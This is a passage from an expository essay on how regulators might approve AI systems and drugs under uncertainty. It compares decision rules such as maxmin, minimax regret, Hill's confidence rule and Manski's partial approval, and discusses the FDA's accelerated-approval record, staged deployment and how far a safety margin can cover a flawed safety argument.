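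Minimax regret does not explain Ellsberg's choices. As Ellsberg noted, a player who minimized regret would be indifferent within each pair of bets. Another weakness is that an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the new system causes 4 deaths if real patients resemble the test cases and 14 if they don't, while a rival system causes 30 deaths in the first situation and 2 in the second. With the rival included, the largest regret is 12 for the new system, 8 for present practice and 26 for the rival. The regulator now keeps present practice, even though the facts about it and the new system haven't changed.

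### More confidence for higher stakes

In a dialogue by Ellsberg, someone defends a cautious choice by saying of their own best estimate, "I'd back it if we were betting with pennies". The philosopher and economist Brian Hill has turned that thought into a decision rule. In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (2018), he compares two patients who each have a two-thirds chance of a disease that calls for invasive treatment. All the tests on the first patient support that figure, while the tests on the second conflict and two-thirds is just the doctor's best guess. An expected-value calculation leads to the same treatment for both, but Hill thinks a doctor could reasonably be more careful with the second.

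Hill replaces the single set C with a series of sets, each inside the next. A small set contains only the most credible probabilities and supports precise judgments, but with little confidence. As the sets get larger, the judgments become vaguer and confidence in them rises. The higher the stakes, the larger the set the decision maker has to use. Hill compares the sets to a scientific community, with a few leading researchers at the center and wider circles of scientists around them. A minor decision can rest on what the leading researchers agree on, but a major one needs the agreement of the whole community.

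Suppose the regulator's best guess for the new system is 9 deaths, with moderate confidence in a range from 8.5 to 9.5 and high confidence only in the full range from 4 to 14. For a trial in a few clinics, it might use the moderate-confidence range and approve the trial, because the worst case is 9.5. For a national rollout, it would use the full range and refuse, at least if it applies maxmin within the range.

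The UN's climate panel already reports its findings in a form that Hill's rule could use. Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, gives the example of climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The panel's best estimate is 3°C. It has high confidence that the figure is likely between 2.5 and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely below 5°C. These confidence levels summarize how much evidence there is, how good it is, and how far experts agree, and the panel instructs its authors not to read them as probabilities.

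Someone still has to decide how much confidence each level of stakes requires. Hill treats this as a value judgment, like deciding how much worse a death is than an unnecessary hospital visit. Experts could supply the ranges, and officials could decide how cautious to be. This division of labor is attractive for a regulator, but an official who dislikes a product could call almost any decision high-stakes.

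### When present practice is uncertain too

The example so far assumes that everyone knows present practice causes exactly 10 deaths. Hospitals often don't know the number because they never counted. Suppose the true figure could be anywhere from 8 to 16.

Under maxmin, the regulator now chooses the new system, because its worst case is 14 deaths and the worst case under present practice is 16. Comparing the midpoints, 9 and 12, leads to the same choice. So does minimax regret, because the largest regret from approving the new system is 6 (14 deaths when present practice would have caused 8) and the largest from refusing it is 12 (16 deaths when the new system would have caused 4). If the regulator can split the patients, giving the new system to two-thirds of them minimizes the largest regret, which falls to 4.

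The evidence about the new system is the same in both versions, but less is known about present practice in one of them. Caution about ambiguity favors whichever option people understand better, which may not be the one they are used to. Ellsberg expected his rule to favor familiar practices, "even perhaps at high risk", because people usually feel they know the odds. He added that this confidence may come from overlooking some dangers. A regulator who intends to judge a new AI system by its worst case should therefore judge the doctors, drivers or older software it would replace the same way.

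### Turning down a free test

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that Ellsberg's choices are mistakes. They borrow Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality, under which a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after someone has explained what it involves. Ellsberg's choices look reasonable in a single bet, they say, but become embarrassing once the person makes several decisions in a row and learns something along the way.

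The working paper *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008) uses an urn in its examples, but the same numbers work for a patient. Suppose a patient has illness X with a probability of one third and otherwise has Y or Z, whose separate probabilities are unknown. One drug cures X and Z, and another cures Y and Z. A doctor who follows maxmin will choose the second drug, because it has a two-thirds chance of working, while the first drug's chance could be as low as one third.

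Now someone offers a free test that shows whether the patient has Z. If the result is positive, either drug will work. If it is negative, the drug for X has at least a one-third chance of working, while the drug for Y might have no chance, since Y could be vanishingly rare. The doctor therefore switches to the drug for X. But before the test, the drug for X had a worst case of one third, while the drug for Y, the original plan, had a guaranteed two-thirds chance of working. A doctor who foresees the switch will turn down the free test to avoid it.

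A doctor who doesn't anticipate switching drugs can end up worse off for certain. Suppose the drug for X and Z is available immediately at no charge, while waiting for the test result costs a small fee and keeps both drugs available. The doctor pays the fee, intending to use the drug for Y and Z, but switches to the drug for X and Z after a negative result, and so has paid for a treatment that was free at the start.

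One way to avoid the problem is to stick to the original plan no matter what. Al-Najjar and Weinstein answer with an example about sunk costs, adapted here to Ellsberg's colors. A player can pay a fee to receive $10 if the ball is yellow. If it is not yellow, the player bets on red or black for the same prize. If the fee is $3, a player who follows maxmin and sticks to the plan will pay it and later bet on black. If the fee is $4, the player will decline and later bet on red. The player has the same information when placing the bet in both cases, and the fee has already been paid or saved. Most economics teachers would consider it an error to let the fee affect the bet.

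Other theorists have proposed that people revise the set of probabilities so that the plan still looks best. In the medical example, the doctor would have to stop considering probabilities below one in six for illness Y, even though the negative test did not exclude them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this hard to accept because beliefs should change in response to new facts, and the doctor is changing them to protect an earlier decision.

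They also have an explanation for why so many people make Ellsberg's choices. In everyday life, someone who offers a bet often knows more about it than the person taking it, so being wary of unknown odds is a good habit. People then carry the habit into an experiment where nobody is trying to trick them.

### The replies

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepts the examples but objects to the phrase "information aversion". The doctor who refuses the test gives up information in order to carry out a plan. If the doctor could take the test and also make a binding commitment to the original drug, the doctor would have no reason to refuse. Siniscalchi shows that free information can never make a person worse off if they can make such commitments, since they can always commit to ignoring it.

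The title refers to three desirable features of a theory of choice: it allows any attitude toward ambiguity, decisions depend only on what can still happen, and people carry out their plans. A theory can fully satisfy any two of these, but not all three. Siniscalchi thinks that which one to weaken is a matter of taste, and that Al-Najjar and Weinstein wrongly treat their own preference as a requirement of rationality.

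This reply works better for a regulator than for a gambler. An agency can publish its approval rule before a trial begins and commit to following it. Drug regulators already ask companies to fix their analysis plans in advance. But the commitment may be hard to keep. An agency that had promised to use the drug for Y would have to do so after a negative test, even though its own rule would then favor the drug for X.

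*Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling*, a 2009 working paper, objects on more technical grounds that many of the criticisms do not apply to several newer models of ambiguity, and that urn examples are not the best way to see why sensible people might be cautious. Al-Najjar and Weinstein maintain that the problems arise in any theory that treats Ellsberg's choices as rational and ambiguity aversion as a taste. They explicitly exclude minimax regret from their critique.

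Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, question whether a rational person must always assign a probability. They ask for the probability that all "cydophines" are "abordites", two words that mean nothing to the reader. It would be strange to call someone rational for picking 50 percent, or 72.3 percent, without any basis and then acting consistently on that number. They argue that beliefs should fit the evidence as well as one another, and that a person who has no good reason for a probability should admit it.

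Their more practical example is a health official deciding whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine prevents deaths from a virus but can also kill, and nobody knows either rate. With so many babies involved, some will probably die whatever the official decides. The official could keep to the default until there is good reason to change, or could compare the worst cases (maxmin). Gilboa and colleagues concede that keeping to the default can bias decisions toward the status quo and that maxmin violates the sure-thing principle. They think an invented prior is no better, and that some decisions may have no perfectly rational answer.

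The philosopher John Broome, whom Hill quotes, would tell the official to "Stick with expected value theory" and do the best possible job with the probabilities. That advice is sound when several reasonable priors lead to the same decision. But in the example with known present practice, the evidence allows both an estimate of 9, which leads a reviewer to approve the system, and an estimate of 11, which leads a reviewer to refuse it.

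### Should a regulator dislike ambiguity?

A person betting on an urn can follow their own preference, but a regulator chooses for millions of people whose preferences differ. Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred the urn with known odds, but some were indifferent and a small minority preferred the unknown one. The pattern is also less reliable for losses than for gains. In some experiments, people facing losses have preferred the ambiguous option, and someone with a fatal disease may well feel that way about an untested drug. An official's personal discomfort with unknown odds does not seem a good reason to override those patients' preferences.

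A regulator also makes many decisions, so some of its mistakes will cancel out. Suppose it faces 100 new systems like the one in the example, each with a true rate that is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 14. If it approves them all, their average rate will almost certainly be close to 9, and the chance that it exceeds 10 is less than 1 in 3,000. If it refuses them all because of the worst case, it gives up about 1 life per 100,000 patients with each refusal, on average.

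The argument fails if the systems share a flaw. If all 100 developers used the same unrealistic test cases, for example, the true rates could all be near 14. Because a common error does not average out as independent errors do, a regulator has more reason to worry about the test method than about bad luck in any one test.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's own explanation also supports caution, because they agree that a person should be wary when someone else is better informed and may have opposing interests. An AI developer usually knows more about its product than the regulator does, and can choose which results to submit. The regulator is then like someone invited to bet by a stranger, and the wariness that Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider out of place in experiments is appropriate. On their account, though, the amount of caution should depend on how much control the developer had over the evidence.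 A new system that an independent laboratory has tested on secret cases would deserve less caution than an older one whose maker supplied all the data.

Officials also have to justify their decisions. It is hard to tell a bereaved family that the agency approved a system because somebody assumed an expected rate of 9. The approval is easier to defend if the agency can show that the system was acceptable across the whole credible range. But refusing a good system also leads to deaths, and the families of those patients rarely find out. A regulator that uses the worst case mainly because it is easier to explain is putting its own protection ahead of the patients'.

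### What each rule does to the bar

Suppose present practice causes exactly 10 deaths per 100,000, and the evidence on a new system puts its death rate within w of a midpoint m. More testing makes w smaller. The table shows the highest m at which the regulator would approve the system for everyone. The smooth model again uses squared deaths and gives equal weight to both ends of the range. Hill's rule applies maxmin within the range that the stakes require.

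| Rule | Well-tested system, w = 2 | Less-tested system, w = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value at the midpoint | 10 | 10 |
| Minimax regret, all or nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Smooth model | 9.8 | 8.7 |
| Ellsberg's rule, ρ = 0.5 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Hill's rule | 8 to 10, depending on the stakes | 5 to 10, depending on the stakes |
| Maxmin | 8 | 5 |

Under maxmin the bar is 10 − w, so the less-tested system has to look twice as safe as present practice. This is nearly the same as the ordinary fixed standard, because a regulator who requires the upper confidence bound to be below the limit is applying maxmin with the confidence interval as the set of possibilities. Maxmin is stricter than the usual standard only when the regulator widens the range to cover doubts that the interval leaves out, such as whether the test cases are realistic. The bar then depends heavily on how bad a rate the regulator can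 imagine. If someone argues that the true rate could be 10 points above the midpoint, no system can pass unless its midpoint is zero.

The margin also depends on what the regulator knows about present practice. If the death rate under present practice is uncertain by 4 in either direction, the maxmin margin for the less-tested system shrinks from 5 to 1, because the margin is the difference between the two uncertainties. The well-tested system could pass even if its midpoint were 2 deaths higher than present practice's. This result follows from the same rule, though few people who call for stricter standards for AI have it in mind.

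Ellsberg's rule and the smooth model are both stricter with a less-tested system, though not as strict as maxmin. Under Hill's rule, the added strictness is large for a national rollout and small or absent for a minor trial. With all three, the regulator must choose a number or a curve, and none provides a way to find the right one. But the choice is at least visible, so others can argue about it. The expected-value formula for the shifting bar has no term for disliking ambiguity.

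Minimax regret gives a different kind of answer. When the range is symmetric, the bar stays at 10 however wide the range is, because wider uncertainty adds as much to the regret from refusing a good system as to the regret from approving a bad one. What changes is the share of patients who get the new system:

share = 1/2 + (10 − m) / (2w)

The share can't go below 0 or above 1. With a midpoint of 9, it is 75 percent for the well-tested system and 60 percent for the less-tested one. As the evidence gets weaker, the share moves toward one half. The formula also assigns 40 percent of patients to a less-tested system with a midpoint of 11, even though that system looks worse than present practice. Many people would object to that, especially if nobody planned to measure the results.

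For rare harms the range is usually lopsided, so minimax regret can also lead to a stricter bar. Suppose nurses make 1 serious triage error per 1,000 patients. System B made one error in 2,000 uses, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.03 to 2.4 per 1,000, using a 95 percent bound on each side. Approving B could add 1.4 errors per 1,000, and refusing it could forgo a reduction of about 0.97. A regulator using minimax regret who could only approve or refuse B would therefore refuse it, even though B's measured rate is half the nurses' rate. If the regulator could split patients between B and the nurses, B would get about 42 percent of them. System A would get all of them, because its upper bound of 0.63 per 1,000 is below the nurses' rate.

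## The case for limiting exposure instead of raising the bar

Minimax regret would assign about 42 percent of patients to System B, and their results would soon supply some of the evidence that B lacks. Supporters of staged deployment build their policy around gathering evidence this way. They would let a poorly tested product reach a limited number of people, measure what happens, and then expand its use or end it. The standard for full approval would stay the same for every product.

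Suppose a regulator lets clinics use B on 10,000 patients, with a nurse reading every recommendation. If B keeps making errors at its measured rate, it would then have made six errors in 12,000 uses and would pass. Because real patients would be describing their own symptoms, the new uses would also help show whether the original test cases were realistic.

If B is as bad as its upper bound, the nurses would have about 24 errors to catch. The regulator could limit the damage by ending the program if B makes four or more errors in the first 2,000 patients. This stopping rule would have about a 70 percent chance of stopping the bad version of B and only a 2 percent chance of wrongly stopping a version with a true rate of 0.5 errors per 1,000 patients.

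### Manski's partial approval

Manski (2007), in *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval*, applied minimax regret to one year's patients after another. Suppose that people with a deadly disease live an average of 3.5 of the next five years on the existing treatment, and that nobody knows anything about a new drug. It might kill everyone within a year, for an average of 0, or keep everyone alive, for an average of 5. The share of patients who should get the drug is

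share = (best case − existing average) / (best case − worst case)

which is 1.5/5, or 30 percent. By the next year, 10 percent of the first patients on the drug have died. The other 90 percent have lived at least one year and may live all five, so the drug's average must be between 0.9 and 4.5. The share for the second year's patients is therefore 28 percent. Manski continued the example until the first patients had completed five years.

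| Years since the drug's introduction | Possible average on the drug, in years lived | Share of new patients who get it | Average years lived by that year's patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 5 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 1 | 0.90 to 4.50 | 28% | 3.72 |
| 2 | 1.78 to 4.42 | 35% | 3.78 |
| 3 | 2.64 to 4.36 | 50% | 3.90 |
| 4 | 3.48 to 4.32 | 98% | 4.28 |
| 5 | 4.30 | 100% | 4.30 |

The drug in this example works. Over the first five years, partial approval gives patients about half the benefit of immediate approval for everyone, while waiting for the final results would have given them none. If 30 percent of the drug's patients had instead died in the first year, even its best case would have been 3.5 years, no better than the existing treatment, and its share would have quickly fallen to zero.

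The rule works less well when the difference between treatments is small and slow to appear. In Manski's second example, a $5,000 treatment for a chronic disease of aging is slightly worse value than no treatment if a year in full health is worth $10,000. Under the rule, 48 to 74 percent of new patients still receive it in each of the first 17 years. The loss is only about $2,100 per patient treated, but it lasts a long time.

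Assigning every patient at random would require radical changes to American health care, so Manski proposed a more modest version for the FDA. A drug would go through laboratory work and early trials as it does now. The company would then run a final trial long enough to measure the outcomes patients care about, such as survival, instead of surrogates (stand-in measures such as cholesterol). During the trial, the FDA would license the company to sell a limited quantity for a limited time, perhaps a year. An expert board would judge the best and worst cases from the latest results, and the FDA would use the formula to set the next quantity. When the trial ended, the agency would either lift the cap or ban further sales.

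Longer trials are central to the plan because Manski thinks most mistaken approvals come from measuring the wrong outcome or studying unrepresentative volunteers, and relatively few from small samples. He expects companies and patients to accept longer trials if some sales can begin in the meantime. Those sales would also provide evidence, but it would be weaker than a trial's because doctors and patients would choose who got the drug.

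The blog Healthcare Economist objected that it is hard to justify limiting a drug that helps people, or selling one that may harm them, but the regulator doesn't know which kind of drug it has. The blog's practical objections are harder to answer. Insurers might refuse to pay until full approval, which could leave few patients able to afford any of the drug, and longer trials would make development even more expensive.

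Partial approval also means that people with the same illness get different treatment. Manski replied that they all have the same chance of getting the drug beforehand, and that doctors already accept this in clinical trials when nobody knows which treatment is better. This defense fits random assignment better than capped sales, because under a cap the drug might go mostly to patients with good insurance or well-informed doctors.

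### What waiting is worth

A regulator could also wait before allowing any use at all. Suppose a state would have to spend $100 million to replace its nurse phone line with a triage tool, and could not get the money back. The tool is equally likely to be worth $180 million or $60 million, so buying it now gains $20 million on average. If the state can learn next year which value is right, it will buy the tool only if it is worth $180 million. Waiting therefore gains $80 million half the time, or $40 million on average. The state should wait unless a year's delay costs more than $20 million.

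In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that even a planner who is indifferent to risk should demand more from a project that develops wild land if nobody can restore the land afterward and better information is coming.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck worked out how much more in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In their basic model, a decision maker can start a project at any time by paying a fixed cost that nobody can recover. The benefit is what the project would be worth if it started today, and it drifts up and down at random. Its volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of its percentage change over a year. The interest rate, r, is the yearly discount on future benefits. The payout rate, d, is the share of the project's value that the decision maker gives up in each year of waiting. The project should go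 ahead when

benefit / cost ≥ b / (b − 1)

where b = 1/2 − (r − d)/σ² + √[((r − d)/σ² − 1/2)² + 2r/σ²]

When r and d are both 4 percent and there is no volatility, the required ratio of benefit to cost is 1, as in the ordinary cost-benefit test. At 20 percent volatility, b is 2 and the benefit must be twice the cost. At 40 percent, it must be about 3.7 times the cost. The table keeps the interest rate at 4 percent and varies the cost of waiting.

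| Payout rate | Required ratio at 20% volatility | Required ratio at 40% volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 8% | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 16% | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The required ratio falls quickly as delay causes greater losses, so a drug for a rapidly fatal disease should need a much smaller premium than a new cosmetic. Dixit and Pindyck also assume that the decision maker can see the project's current value for free, can wait forever, and has no competitor who might act first.

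Volatility measures how far the estimate will move in the future, not how little anyone knows today, so the 40 percent column does not give the margin for a product just because it is poorly tested. If no new evidence about B is coming, its estimated value will not move, and waiting gains nothing, however weak the present evidence is.

The prospect of better information does not always justify more caution now. In *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (2000), Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich studied harms that build up with consumption, such as those from greenhouse gases. If society can still cut back later, expecting better science makes it more useful to keep options open, but it also makes the future less worrying because people will be able to adjust. In a standard version of the model, which effect is stronger depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how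 quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. Society should be more careful today if this measure is below 1 and less careful if it is above 1. Economists often assume values above 1.

### When the evidence comes only from use

Suppose people can learn what the triage tool is worth only by using it. If the state waited a year, the odds would still be even and it would lose a year of benefit. Buying the tool for everyone immediately would give the state an expected gain of $20 million. If a $5 million pilot in one county would reveal the tool's worth, running it first would raise the expected gain to $35 million, before counting the cost of the delay. When evidence can come only from use, the need for better evidence is a reason to start small rather than to wait.

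Economists who model AI adoption disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how society learns of AI's harms. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2024) assumes that society learns about the danger as time passes. In its model, adoption should be slow at first and speed up if no disaster appears. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Joshua Gans, 2025) assumes that regulators learn about harms from real use. This generally favors faster adoption, because harms come to light sooner, and the case is stronger if society can reverse the adoption.

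Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a company decides how far to scale a technology and can never scale it back. The company may know more than the regulator, and it cares less than society does about the harm or gains more from success. The regulator caps the scale and revises the cap as evidence comes in from use or the passage of time. Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that this moving cap gives the best guaranteed result on average, whatever the company privately knows and however eager it is to scale. When there are finitely many possible scales, it is also the only policy that both provides this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it partway.

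The cap works because a company that goes slower than the regulator allows usually has a reason, such as a worrying private result or important news it expects. Slowing down then helps everyone, so the regulator doesn't need to learn what the company knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that delay can give people time to develop protections, such as vaccines or better safety methods.

To set a cap, the regulator still needs a prior probability that the technology is harmful and an estimate of how its benefits and harms grow with scale. Reviewers who could not agree on a prior for B would also disagree about where to set the cap. But a cap may be easier to agree on than full approval, because less is at stake and the regulator can soon revise it.

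### The record of accelerated approval

In 1992, during the AIDS crisis, the FDA created a partly similar system called accelerated approval. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a surrogate measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For cancer drugs, that measure is often tumor shrinkage. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. Accelerated approval lowers the bar for entry but, unlike Manski's licenses, does not cap sales while the company gathers the missing evidence.

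Ronnebaum's *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* reviews the accelerated approvals granted from 1992 through 2025, excluding vaccines and gene and cell therapies. Companies had confirmed a benefit for 60 percent, were still running trials for 26 percent, and had lost or given up the approval for 14 percent. The proportions for cancer are almost the same. BioCentury's *FDA's April approvals include slimmer label for Xpovio, two NMEs* (2026) reports 124 conversions to full approval and 31 withdrawals, and FDA's *Ongoing* listed 56 unconfirmed cancer approvals in July 2026. Among the cancer approvals with a final outcome, about one in five were withdrawn.

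According to Ronnebaum, the median time to full approval fell from 46 months in 1992–2014 to 34 months in 2015–2025. Some of that improvement may not be real, because the recent figure leaves out drugs whose trials are still running. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* found that, among cancer approvals granted from 1992 to 2022, withdrawal took longer than conversion to full approval, with a median of 3.8 years compared with 3.1. Time to withdrawal varies widely. On FDA's *Withdrawn* list, the lymphoma drug Ukoniq lasted about 16 months and another, Istodax, lasted ten years.

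A cancer drug can receive full approval without evidence that it helps people live longer or feel better. *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2024) followed 46 accelerated approvals granted from 2013 through 2017 for more than five years. In confirmatory trials, 20 (43 percent) showed a benefit in survival or quality of life, 19 showed neither, and 7 had no results yet. Of 48 conversions to full approval, 29 again relied on surrogate measures. The confirmation rate therefore overstates how often later evidence settled the original doubt about a drug's benefit.

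Early access has still helped many patients. Cancer drugs reached the market a median of 3.1 years sooner than they otherwise would have, according to FDA's *Project Confirm*. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated that about 179,000 people in Medicare, the US insurance program for older adults, gained a total of about 76,000 years of life from early access to drugs under 90 such approvals, at an extra cost to Medicare of $20.1 billion. But three of the approvals accounted for 68 percent of the gain. Only 45 percent of the patients received a drug shown to extend life, and 17 percent received one for a use that later lost its approval.

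A cap on sales would have reduced the benefits along with the harms. If the FDA had halved the early use of all 90 approvals, about 15,000 fewer people would have taken a drug for a use that later lost approval, but patients would have lost roughly 38,000 years of life (assuming the gains are proportional to use). The loss would probably have been smaller under Manski's formula, since the FDA would have raised the caps on the best drugs as survival data came in. Even so, a regulator who limits every new product gives up the most benefit on the few that turn out to be very good.

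### Trials that fall behind

A company whose drug is already on sale has little reason to hurry a trial that might end those sales. If the drug earns $200 million a year and the company privately expects the trial to fail, each year of delay is worth up to $200 million. Enrolling patients is also harder, because few want to risk getting a placebo when a doctor can prescribe the drug.

In 2022 federal inspectors found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had missed their original completion dates (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, 2026). The most extreme case on the FDA's cancer list is Folotyn, a lymphoma drug that the agency approved in September 2009. Its maker originally agreed to submit the final trial report by June 2017, but the benefit was still unconfirmed in July 2026.

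Congress changed the law in late 2022, after an outcry over the FDA's approval of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm. The FDA can now require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and it has a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs. Companies must report their progress every 180 days instead of once a year. In later guidance, the FDA said it generally counts a trial as under way only if the company has begun enrolling patients, has a realistic completion date, and can show progress toward it.

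Some evidence supports requiring confirmatory trials to start early. In FDA cancer data, conversion to full approval took an average of three years when the confirmatory trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval and 4.9 years when it began later, according to Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway*. Companies may start trials sooner for drugs they trust or diseases that are easy to study, so the requirement itself might save less than the 1.9-year difference.

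Some trials are still late. In *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, Dardouri and DiStefano found 24 overdue trial requirements in January 2026. Half were less than about five months late, but seven were more than a year late, one of them by 59 months. Some of these obligations date from before the reform, so it is too early to judge the law by them.

A license that expires would give companies a stronger incentive. Under accelerated approval, a drug usually stays on the market until someone acts to remove it, and Ronnebaum found that companies themselves requested 92 percent of withdrawals. Under Manski's plan, the company would need a new license for each period, so the FDA could end sales by declining to renew. The agency would have to be willing to do that even when patients already depended on the drug.

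### Harms that limited use can miss

Limited use reveals common, fast harms much better than rare ones. If a triage tool has a flaw that kills 1 person in 100,000, a trial run with 10,000 patients has about a 90 percent chance of ending without a death from it. The tool would kill about 100 people in 10 million uses. The regulator would need about 300,000 uses to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such death, and someone would have to recognize the cause.

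Slow harms are a problem even for Manski's formula. Suppose the new drug in the first example has the same record for four years and then kills every remaining patient in the fifth. At the end of the fourth year, the formula still assigns it to 98 percent of new patients. The formula's worst case is what is about to happen, but it looks mild because the calculation counts only five years of life. Patients on the drug live an average of 3.48 of those years, compared with 3.5 on the existing treatment, even though 60 percent of patients on the existing treatment are still alive at the end. In a 2009 version of the proposal, Manski argued that longer studies could limit problems like those with Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. But a study has to last about as long as the harm takes to develop, and nobody may know how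 long that is for a new kind of product.

Small programs also get unusually careful supervision. The nurse who reads every recommendation B makes in a few clinics will probably not be there when millions of people use it at home. A pilot in one clinic also can't reveal harms that appear only at scale. If one tool advised a whole city, an error in an update could send thousands of people to emergency departments on the same night.

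Staging also depends on being able to stop. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can shut off access within minutes. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can download them and the company cannot get the copies back. It could offer the model on its own servers first and publish the weights later, but the first stage would reveal little about what people might do after retraining the model to remove its safeguards. Publication is therefore close to all-or-nothing. A regulator worried about publication has to set a higher bar beforehand, or wait if useful evidence is likely to come from somewhere else.

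## Can a larger margin cover a mistaken safety argument?

When a company can't take a product back, the regulator has to rely on the evidence available before release. Besides providing test results, the maker of System B would have to argue that its test cases resemble real patients, that its graders recognized every serious error, and that the software on sale is the version that was tested. Engineers call this kind of argument, together with its evidence, a safety case.

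A stricter performance requirement would push B's maker to lower the measured error rate. But if one step of the safety case is wrong, doing so may not lower the real error rate.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A risk calculation gives the probability of a disaster on the condition that the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put the missing part into a formula. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

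P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Expert reports normally give only P(X given A). One example is a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would create "strange matter" that could convert the whole planet. Physicists put the chance of this below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Their analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, as Ord and colleagues supposed, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 percent. If the chance of disaster given a flawed argument is 1 in 1,000 (an illustrative figure), the second half of the formula comes to 3 in a million. That is 1,500 times the published limit, so making the limit a thousand times smaller would hardly change the total.

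The argument did turn out to have a flaw. It relied on the fact that natural particle collisions had not destroyed planets and stars. But nobody could observe the destruction of their own planet and live to report it, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. After correcting for it, they put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year. The experts had missed something important, but their conclusion still held, so the chance of disaster can be very small even when the safety argument is flawed.

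Ord and colleagues sort mistakes into those of theory, model and calculation, which roughly match the last three of Hansson's five sources of failure. Two of their examples show that whether a margin covers a mistake depends on the mistake's size. In 1954 the American nuclear test Castle Bravo released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers' model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Doubling the highest prediction would have just covered the actual yield. Lord Kelvin, who did not know about radioactivity, calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Its real age is about 4.5 billion years, so even multiplying his upper estimate by 100 would not have been enough.

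Doubt about a safety argument could lower the estimated risk as well as raise it. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking about colliders, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. With an estimate that low, nearly all the remaining risk must come from the possibility that the argument is mistaken. This reasoning is weaker for a triage tool, because its error rate is not close to zero and its test may have been harder than real use.

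### One failure in 99

How large could the second half of the formula be? In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) considered an expert who is willing to state only that, with confidence c, the probability that a system fails on a given use is at most p. Confidence here means how strongly the expert believes the claim after allowing for doubts about the assumptions, not the 95 percent attached to an ordinary confidence bound.

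In the worst case consistent with that statement, the failure probability is exactly p if the expert is right and 100 percent if the expert is wrong. The overall chance of failure can therefore be as high as

c × p + (1 − c)

With p at 1 in 10,000 and c at 99 percent, this is 0.000099 + 0.01, or about 1 in 99. The table gives the result for other values.

| Claimed failure probability | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence | 99.99% confidence |
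|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 91 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 909 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 99 | 1 in 909 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

At 99 percent confidence, requiring perfect performance instead of allowing 1 failure in 1,000 only lowers the overall chance of failure from 1 in 91 to 1 in 100. To lower that chance to 1 in 1,000 while claiming a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the expert would need about 99.91 percent confidence in the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would express the even higher confidence that stricter targets require, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

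The bound is also extremely pessimistic. It assumes that a triage tool with a flawed safety case would fail every patient, which nobody expects of a tool that has handled thousands of cases. Bloomfield and colleagues mention an alternative for an expert who is sure that the true failure rate is at most 100 times the claimed one. In the example, the failure probability would then be 1 in 100 if the claim were false, and the overall chance of failure would be about 1 in 5,000. Claiming a rate ten times lower would also make the overall chance ten times lower, so a larger margin would help again. But they warn that such a limit is hard to defend, and Kelvin's estimate was wrong by more than a factor of 100.

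Doubt can dominate the result even without the worst-case assumption. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 safety experts to judge a safety function from a nuclear case study. Three gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90 percent confident that it would fail less than once in 100 uses, but their answers implied an average failure probability of about 1 in 100, because the small chance of a much higher failure rate raised the average.

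### Six volunteers in London

Drug developers leave a margin between the dose animals tolerate and the first dose people receive. In March 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an experimental antibody for leukemia and autoimmune diseases. It acts on CD28, a receptor on the immune system's T cells. *Dynamics of a Cytokine Storm* explains that these cells normally need two signals to become active, but TGN1412 could activate them with only one.

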